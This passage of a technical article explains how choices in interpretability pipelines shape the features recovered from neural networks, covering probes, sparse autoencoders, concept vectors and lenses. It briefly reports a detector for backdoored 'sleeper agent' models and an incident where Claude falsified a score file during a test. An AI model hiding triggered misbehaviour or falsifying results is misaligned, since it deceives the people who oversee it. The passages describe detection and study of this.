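# How the interpretability pipeline shapes the features it recovers

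## What an interpretability pipeline is and which choices it contains

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of numerical operations governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write a training procedure that sets the weights automatically, and people can learn almost nothing by reading them directly. Researchers therefore look at the numbers that a network produces while it runs and try to describe them in terms people understand, for example that one layer holds the sentiment of a review and another holds the language of the text. A property reported in this way is usually called a feature.

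An interpretability pipeline is the sequence of choices that leads from a network to a reported feature. An analyst has to make these choices because no instrument displays features directly. She decides which concepts to look for, how to read the network's internal numbers, which inputs to run, how to split the numbers into parts and what to call the parts. Two teams can study the same network, make different but reasonable choices, and report different features. This raises the question of how much a reported feature depends on the network and how much on the pipeline.

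### Activations and directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation, written $h$. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, analysts often take $h$ from the residual stream, a vector that each layer updates by adding its output.

A single entry of $h$, loosely a neuron, seldom has one clean meaning. Researchers who collect the inputs on which a neuron is most active often find an unrelated mixture, and they call such neurons polysemantic. Most methods therefore look for directions, which combine many neurons in fixed proportions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea as an equation. If the features of an input have values $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and each feature has its own direction $w_i$, then

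$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n .$$

The value $f_i$ can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the input. Only the step from the values to the activation is linear.

Many interpretability methods start from the working assumption that a feature is a direction, which holds for some properties in some networks. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the vector for "queen", as if gender had a direction. But such analogies don't always work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, reached 75 per cent accuracy on one collection of them and less than 30 per cent on a larger one. The survey also lists cases where a straight line doesn't fit, including language models that place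 the days of the week on a circle.

A space of $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap, holds them in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, where each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the networks represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

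*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how overlap between feature directions can lose information. Three directions of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has inner product $-\tfrac12$. If only feature 1 is active, with value $t$, measuring $h$ along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the feature values exactly. If all three features are active with the same value, their vectors cancel and $h$ is zero, so no method can tell this input from one with no active features. When features are rare, such collisions are even rarer, so the network gains extra capacity with little loss of information.

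The idea that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not settle whether it is true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite work in which such neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons for all its features. Shi and colleagues describe the simplest way this can happen. When two perpendicular feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular.

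### What counts as a feature

Elhage and colleagues tried to pin the word down and came away with three working definitions, none of which fully satisfied them.

The broadest definition of a feature is any function of the input. This definition treats the mixture "cat plus car" as no less a feature than "cat" or "car", although researchers repeatedly found the same unmixed properties across models. A narrower definition requires a feature to be a property that people understand. That fits the examples that got the field started, but it excludes anything unfamiliar. If AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures, relied on a chemical regularity that no chemist has yet described, that regularity would not count. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they concede that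 this is slightly circular. Their definition is also hard to apply to a particular candidate, because it refers to a network that usually nobody has trained.

Later authors have not agreed on a definition of "feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of a representation a feature and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A direction that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output is therefore a feature under the first definition but not the second. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to an older distinction between vehicle and content. "Feature" sometimes means the vehicle,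 which is the part of the network that carries information (a neuron, a direction), and sometimes the content, which is what the information is about (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge).

Researchers disagree about what "feature" means and also about whether a network has one correct set of features. If large networks reliably dedicate neurons to the same properties, then a correct list of features exists and a method can get it wrong. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, much as biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one. Defining a feature as a property that is represented in activations according to a given method leaves the question open.

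### Two routes from activations to features

The supervised route begins with a concept. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a language model represents the sentiment of film reviews. She gathers reviews, marks each as positive or negative, runs the model on them and records the activation at one layer. Then she fits a probe, a small model that predicts the mark from the activation. A linear probe computes

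$$\hat y = g(W h + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from fitting to the labelled examples and $g$ turns the resulting scores into a prediction. If the probe does well on fresh reviews, she reports sentiment as a feature of that layer, with the probe's weights as its direction. A cheaper variant skips the fitting and subtracts the average activation of the negative reviews from that of the positive ones.

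The unsupervised route begins with activations and nothing else. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents the absence of any need for labels as a main advantage. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns each activation into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = D z .$$

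Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers by zero. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, and the entries of $z$ give the amount of each. One dictionary direction, together with the rule for when its entry is active, makes up a latent. Training adjusts all the parameters to minimise

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\left[\, \lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \right]$$

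over activations from a large body of text. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the absolute values of $z$, so every active latent costs something, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accurate rebuilding and sparsity.

The analyst wants to limit the number of active latents. Barez and colleagues explain that the standard objective leaves this count out because the count's derivative is zero almost everywhere, which would give gradient-based training no signal. The sum of absolute values does give a signal, but it can shrink without any gain in sparsity. Halving every entry of $z$ and doubling every column of $D$, for example, halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Practitioners prevent this by holding each column at length one. Some SAE variants drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents instead.

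Dictionaries are usually much larger than the layer they describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary page for the paper. After training, each feature is only a direction and an activation rule. Someone has to read the passages on which it is most active and write a description, such as "words beginning with w". In automated labelling, a language model writes the description, and another model scores how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

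### The five choices

Both routes require a choice of network and layer, which also matters. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only when it specifies the model, the location inside it, the feature and the dataset. Five choices remain once the network and layer are fixed. The target vocabulary is the set of concepts or words that the method can report. The decoder class is the family of functions from which the readout is chosen, such as all linear functions. The dataset supplies the inputs, the decomposition splits each activation into parts, and labelling attaches names to those parts.

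| Choice | Where it enters the supervised route | Where it enters the unsupervised route |
|---|---|---|
| Target vocabulary | At the start, when the analyst names the concept | At the end, in the concepts and words available for descriptions |
| Decoder class | In the family of probes she allows | In the form of the map from $h$ to $z$ |
| Dataset | In the labelled examples for fitting and testing | In the training text, and again in the passages used to inspect each latent |
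| Decomposition | Mostly unstated: a direction for the concept, and an unexamined remainder | In the size of the dictionary and the sparsity constraint |
| Labelling | Before fitting, through the marks on the inputs, whose name passes to the direction | After training, latent by latent |

The effect of the vocabulary is easiest to see when the analyst picks it in advance. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a network trained to continue records of Othello games. Linear probes classified stones as black or white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but classified them as "mine" or "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy in a middle layer. An analyst who had tested only for colour might well have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

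Unsupervised methods also depend on existing vocabulary, because researchers use it to label the features they find. This is true even though nobody names a concept beforehand and much of the methods' appeal is the hope of finding something unexpected. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and it operationalises concepts as natural language descriptions. A latent with a perfectly regular pattern doesn't meet that definition if no one has a description for the pattern.

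### A toy network

The effects of all five choices can be worked out by hand on a very small case. Take a network whose inputs differ in two binary attributes, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 0 or 1. The four combinations $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally likely, so each has probability $\tfrac14$ and neither attribute carries information about the other. At the layer under study the activation is

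$$h = (a, b).$$

For example, $a$ could be "the sentence is French" and $b$ could be "the sentence is a question", but the arithmetic doesn't depend on this interpretation. The layer has as many dimensions as there are attributes, so their directions don't have to overlap. The setup doesn't specify the later layers, so a network could have exactly these activations whether its output depends on $a$ alone or on both attributes.

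### Present, readable, used

A reported feature may support any of three claims about the network. The weakest is that $h$ contains information about a property, which is true if some function of $h$, however complex, predicts the property better than a guess made without $h$.

A more demanding claim is that a stated decoder class can read the information. Shi and colleagues measure this for a property with value $f$ and a readout $\psi$ by

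$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\left[(f - \psi(h))^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)},$$

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a readout no better than always answering with the average. The property counts as readable if some $\psi$ in the class reaches $1 - \varepsilon$, for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. Information can be present and still out of reach for every linear readout, so a poor score from a linear probe does not show that a network lacks it.

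The claim that the network uses the information is about what happens after the layer. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which probes can test, from its use. Testing use requires an intervention, which means changing an activation inside the running network and observing the effect on its output. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with refusals. If a probe on some layer predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. But an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both this activation and the refusal. Replacing the activation and comparing refusal rates shows the activation's effect on refusal for the prompts tested, but the layer still may not be *the* mechanism of refusal.

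The distinction also applies to SAEs. According to Joshi and colleagues, a trained SAE shows that a sparse set of directions reconstructs its training data well, but not that the set is unique. A good description of a latent shows that one can predict when the latent is active. Neither is evidence that the model uses what the SAE found.

Experiments suggest that probes can find information a model does not use and miss information it does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the activation that belong to the objects, yet replacing those parts no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. The middle-layer result is harder to interpret because those parts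 might carry the count in a form the probes could not read, or might only relay some intermediate signal.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses an SAE to check a probe, ranking the SAE's latents separately by how well they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing latents that ranked high on both measures flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that ranked high only on probe alignment. However, the latents come from one particular SAE, so this check depends on a second pipeline with its own choices.

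Some purposes don't require evidence that the model uses a recovered feature. Barez and colleagues discuss a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Its builders took the difference between average activations on two sets of short dialogues, in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Scores along that direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. That is enough for an alarm, even if the direction plays no part in producing the misbehaviour.

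## Target vocabulary: which concepts the method can report

A method's target vocabulary may be a list of English words, a collection of labelled images or the set of words that a language model can output. If the vocabulary lacks the concept that best describes some part of a network, most methods return the closest concept available instead of no result.

In the toy network, for example, let $a$ again mean "the sentence is French" and $b$ "the sentence is a question". The neuron whose value is $a$ is active on two of the four inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Intersection over union (IoU), a common measure of how well a concept matches a neuron, is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

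| Concept | Inputs where it is present | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| French | $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ | $2/2 = 1$ |
| French or a question | $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ | $2/3$ |
| French question | $(1,1)$ | $1/2$ |
| Question | $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ | $1/3$ |

The method reports "French" if its list contains all four concepts, but "French question" if the list contains only the last two, even though the network is the same. The lower score could be a sign that the list is missing the right concept, but real neurons rarely score near 1, so a low score could also mean that the neuron has no clean meaning.

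### Matching neurons to a list

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of matching to convolutional image classifiers. Each unit in these networks produces an activation map, a coarse grid of values showing how strongly the unit responds to each part of an image. For the vocabulary, they merged several existing datasets into one called Broden, which has labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

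The method first runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map. It then sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all locations. Next it enlarges each map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M(x)$. It compares this region with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label for concept $c$, adding up over the images:

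$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$

The unit receives the name of the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Chance alone would hardly ever reach the 0.04 cut-off. If a concept covers a fraction $q$ of the image area and the unit's region falls independently of it, the expected score is about $0.005q/(0.005 + q - 0.005q)$, which is at most 0.005. The cut-off also excludes any concept that covers more than an eighth of the area, however well it describes the unit, because such a concept can score at most $0.005/q$, even if the unit's region lies wholly inside the concept's.

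Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score poorly. Their human evaluation suggests how often this matters. They took units whose descriptions people had already agreed on and asked raters whether the method's label fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels, against 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Bau and colleagues attribute the method's low first-layer score to Broden's colours and textures, which could describe only a minority of those units well. Sometimes the method found a plausible substitute, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines".

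However, the matches also depend on how this network arranged its units. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent, even though the rotated layer contained exactly the same information and the list was the same.

### Building a direction from examples

Network Dissection uses its vocabulary to name units that already exist in the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, for which the vocabulary also determines the direction. To study stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary,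 pointing towards the striped examples.

To test whether the concept matters for a class such as "zebra", the analyst measures how the network's score for that class, $s(h)$, changes when the activation moves slightly along $v_C$:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla s(h(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

The final result, the TCAV score, is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S_C$ is positive.

Kim and colleagues point out that a random set of pictures also produces a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This removes unstable directions, but those that remain can still be labeled with the wrong concept.

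Suppose the toy network's score for some class is $a$, so its gradient is $(1,0)$. An analyst who hasn't thought of "French" collects French questions and compares them with random sentences. The average activations are $(1,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Their difference, scaled to unit length, is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which gives $S_C \approx 0.71$ on every input and a TCAV score of 1. Fresh random sentences give the same direction, so the result passes the significance test. The analyst concludes that "French question" matters to the class, although whether the sentence is a question has no effect on the score.

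As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier on one concept against a related one instead of random examples. Comparing French questions with French statements gives the direction $(0,1)$ and a sensitivity of zero, which exposes the mistake, but the analyst has to think of the right comparison.

The method does well when the right concepts are available. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. But the researchers had built the two candidate explanations, picture and caption, into the experiment and tested only those two.

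### Changing the list and the images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much concept-based explanations depend on the labelled images, the difficulty of the concepts and the number of concepts shown to people.

For the first question, they explained one scene classifier with 365 classes using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), which both have labels for objects and parts. With each dataset, they fitted a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts present in an image. The explanation for "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

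Network Dissection also gave many neurons different labels depending on the dataset. Of the 123 neurons that received a label with both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different ones according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its supplement. One neuron was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Concept activation vectors differed too. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the data, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 92 and 88 per cent.

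These results show that the explanation depends heavily on the labelled dataset, but they don't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because the two datasets differ in their images as well as their labels. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the relabelled neurons respond to several concepts. They rejected this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both labels on the same dataset. But this check may be misleading for nine of the neurons, which were labelled "bus" with Pascal and scored zero for "bus" on ADE20k. ADE20k labels buses "autobus", so the zeros probably reflect the different names and don't rule out a response to buses.

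The second part of the study compared how hard concepts and classes are to learn. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" makes sense if the network recognises toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms, which is less plausible if toilets are harder to learn than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the concepts on features from a standard image network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images containing the concept above the rest, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts were comparable.

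The median score was 7.6 per cent for Broden concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. On a dataset of bird photographs, it was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species. Bathroom scored 43.3 per cent, while the five leading concepts in one method's explanation of it ranged from 39.9 per cent for toilet to 9.6 per cent for screen door. For each of the ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one leading concept was harder than the scene itself.

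The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the scene scores come from a network trained on that task, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on a general-purpose network. Switching to features from a scene network made no significant difference, but the features might still encode a concept in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. The result therefore casts doubt on these explanations but doesn't disprove them.

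In the third part, 125 people recruited online looked at pictures and guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted. Some saw explanations built from 8, 16 or 32 concepts and had to mark which were present. Others saw ten example images for each scene instead.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
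| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants then chose how many concepts they would like an explanation to have, after seeing how accurate explanations of each size were. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit, but this reflects what people prefer more than what they can do. Although recognition fell as the list grew, the accuracy of the guesses barely changed, and nobody did the task with more than 32 concepts.

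Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, and fewer than 32 concepts per explanation. They admit that the first two recommendations are hard to follow because few datasets have concept labels. Much of the later research searches for directions without such labels. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau et al., 2026) traces the research from concept activation vectors through clustering and matrix factorisation to sparse autoencoders.

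Their own method goes back to a dictionary chosen in advance but applies it to the input instead of the activations. They acknowledge that the choice of dictionary determines which concepts the explanation is built from. On handwritten digits, the reconstruction error was almost twice as high with a predefined dictionary of about 10,000 simple line patterns as with 800 learned patterns. The method keeps whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct as a separate element, so the analyst can see how much of each input lies outside the vocabulary.

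### Granularity, omission and correlation

A vocabulary can be too coarse or too fine for what a network represents. When Bau and colleagues merged their datasets, they dropped position from the labels, so a region labelled "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg". The method could then at best report a unit that responded only to left legs as a "leg" detector. In the toy example, the label "French question" is too fine because it is narrower than what the neuron responds to.

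A missing concept can also make another one look better supported than it is. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of a researcher looking for a brain response that represents the ripeness of apples. They measure the response's sensitivity to ripeness as

$$\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)},$$

where $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about ripeness $s$ and $I(s;r)$ is the amount by which knowing the response $r$ reduces it. Suppose that all the red apples in the experiment are ripe, all the green ones are unripe, and the response tracks colour perfectly. Its sensitivity to ripeness is then 1. If the researcher adds colour to the analysis and uses apples that can be ripe while still green, she finds that the response carries no information about ripeness among apples of the same colour.

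The method can confuse two concepts that nearly always occur together, even if both are on the list. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were all pinstripes, probably because executives wear suits and ties. The vector is labeled "CEO" but may partly measure clothing. To separate the two, an analyst would need pictures of executives in other clothes and of other people in suits.

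### Naming directions after discovery

Researchers can also find directions without labels and attach names from a fixed list afterwards. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) does this for CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space of vectors. Each dictionary direction can therefore take the name of the word or phrase whose vector is closest to it by cosine similarity. The list contains 10,000 frequent words and 5,000 frequent two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions.

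This procedure has no equivalent of Network Dissection's 0.04 cut-off, so it names every direction, however poor the best match. If the only candidate names for the toy network's direction $(1,0)$ were "question" at $(0,1)$ and "French question" at $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the cosines would be 0 and 0.71, and the procedure would again select "French question".

Kaushik and colleagues show how much the names given to dictionary directions can mislead. They trained a linear probe to detect blonde hair in photographs and listed the seven directions that contributed most to a positive answer. With a standard SAE, the names included "cactus" and "polar bear". Their own group-sparse version encourages an image and its caption to activate the same latents. Its top names were mostly about blonde hair, but some, such as "girl" and "woman", suggested that the probe also relied on gender.

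They blame the odd names on a mismatch between images and text. Many latents in a standard SAE respond only to images or only to text, and an image-only direction may have no good match among word vectors. If they are right, the name "cactus" doesn't necessarily mean that the probe uses anything related to cacti. The example also shows that a large vocabulary can still give short explanations. The list has 15,000 terms, but the reader sees seven, well within the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues propose.

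### Reading activations through output words

A language model already has a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token a score. An older technique, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to activations from layers before the last. It works poorly in early layers, where the network may use a different coordinate system.

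*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, corrects for this with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation at position $t$ affects the final activation at that position and at later ones, $t'$. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

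$$J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big) .$$

The norm step rescales the vector, and the softmax turns the token scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-ranked tokens are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

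These tokens can reveal intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" ranked high partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the model uses the pattern the lens named.

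The vocabulary also leaves out concepts that need several tokens, unless the method is extended, because a basic J-lens direction stands for a single token. In roughly the first third of the network, readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. There are also more token directions than dimensions, so an activation can be decomposed into them in many ways. To single out the part of the activation that the lens describes, the researchers limit how many directions may combine, and they call the choice of limit somewhat arbitrary.

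The lens does not detect information that has no average effect on the output words. If the toy network's output depends only on $a$, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so changing $b$ does not change the readout. A probe on the same activation would recover $b$ perfectly, though.

Anthropic estimates that the patterns found by the J-lens account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment with a Spanish passage, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in these patterns. Claude then named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Some information about the language must therefore lie outside the swapped patterns, so a concept missing from the readout may still be present in the network.

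A single word also doesn't show what the model is doing with a concept. While Claude was falsifying a score file in a test, the lens ranked the token "realistic" high, and Anthropic suggests that this likely reflected an intention to make the data look plausible. The researchers inferred that intention from the context, since the lens gave only the word.

### Do unsupervised dictionaries avoid the problem?

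Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have an advantage over concept activation vectors because they don't need a list of concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues make the best-known case for SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

Some of the resulting latents group inputs in ways that a labelled dataset could easily have missed. One responds both to code with security flaws and to abstract discussion of such flaws. An analyst collecting examples of "insecure code" would probably not have included essays about security. Many latents respond to the same concept in several languages, and some respond to pictures of it even though the SAEs were trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues also changed the activity of selected latents, and the model's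 behaviour changed in line with the latents' descriptions, so these latents do more than group similar text.

A gap in the vocabulary does less damage to an SAE than to a concept activation vector. In the toy network, collecting French questions gave the concept activation vector the wrong direction, $(1,1)$. An SAE that had found $(1,0)$ would keep that direction even if somebody labelled it "French question". A later researcher could correct the label without retraining anything, or leave the latent unnamed.

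But the vocabulary still limits what readers can learn about the latent. A free-text description is far more flexible than a list of 15,000 terms, though it can only express concepts that the person or language model writing it comes up with. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a proposed description fitted the text on which a latent was active. They chose the latents for this demonstration because their meanings were straightforward, and say that these latents are not representative of the whole set.

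They define specificity as the requirement that the concept is reliably present whenever the latent is active. Specificity alone can't determine how broad the description should be. Whenever the toy latent for $a$ is active, the sentence is French, so it is also "French or a question", and both descriptions score perfectly. To choose between them, an analyst has to look at English questions, where the broader description wrongly predicts that the latent will be active.

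## Decoder class: what counts as readable from an activation

After choosing a concept, an analyst chooses a decoder class, the family of functions from which her probe comes. Most researchers use linear functions, and some use small neural networks. They disagree about whether a more powerful probe gives a better or worse measurement, and the argument starts from the case of a probe with no limits.

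### Probes without limits

In the apple example, $H$ stood for uncertainty and $I$ for the reduction in it. Information theory calls these entropy and mutual information. A property $Y$ that holds for exactly half of the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, and its mutual information with the activation is

$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h).$$

No computation on $h$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$. This result is called the data processing inequality, and it means that $I(Y;g(h)) \le I(Y;h)$ for every function $g$. The two sides are equal if $g$ is invertible. Because a network computes each activation from its input, no layer can hold more information about a property than the input does.

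*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this to BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors, so one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its vectors. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same holds for any network that keeps its inputs distinct, even an untrained one, so an analyst using this measure knows the result before running the probe.

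In practice nobody can compute $H(Y \mid h)$ directly. A probe assigns a probability $q(y \mid h)$ to each label, and its average cost is the cross-entropy $H_q = \mathbb E[-\log_2 q(y \mid h)]$. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes to Zhu and Rudzicz a way of splitting this cost into parts:

$$H_q = H(Y) - I(Y;h) + \text{probe error},$$

where the error measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Since the error is never negative, $H(Y) - H_q$ is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cost gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. Critics worry that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of finding it in the activation. On this view there is no difference between the two.

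Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep probes for each estimate of mutual information and kept the best. For part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, although in theory BERT's vectors can't contain less information. The shortfall must come from the probes, which missed some of the information in the vectors. So even an estimate of mutual information depends on the probes used. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and urge others to define more rigorously how easily a probe can extract information.

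### Information that a given class can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the decoder class part of the quantity. For a class $\mathcal V$ they define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[h](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h).$$

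$f[h](y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct label, and the infimum is the lowest loss that probes in the class can reach or approach. $\varnothing$ means the probe receives no activation. The class must include probes that ignore their input, which guarantees that $I_{\mathcal V}$ is never negative.

If the decoder class $\mathcal V$ contains every function, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is the mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ consists of linear functions that predict the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is proportional to the $R^2$ of linear regression.

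Unlike mutual information, $\mathcal V$-information can grow through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a realistic reader can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. A network's layers can similarly create usable information by putting a property into a form that linear functions can read.

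Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They agree about the data processing inequality but conclude that probing should not try to estimate mutual information. In their view, choosing $\mathcal V$ means hypothesizing about the form in which the network holds the property.

A failed probe is therefore evidence only about the decoder class that the analyst tried. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, add that a probe can also fail because the sample is too small. They tried to read a drone's radial velocity from an image network's activations, and the largest positive correlation between predicted and true velocity was 0.08. But their sample gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.6, and a lower chance of detecting weaker ones, so the result is little evidence against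 a weaker relation.

### The exclusive-or in the toy network

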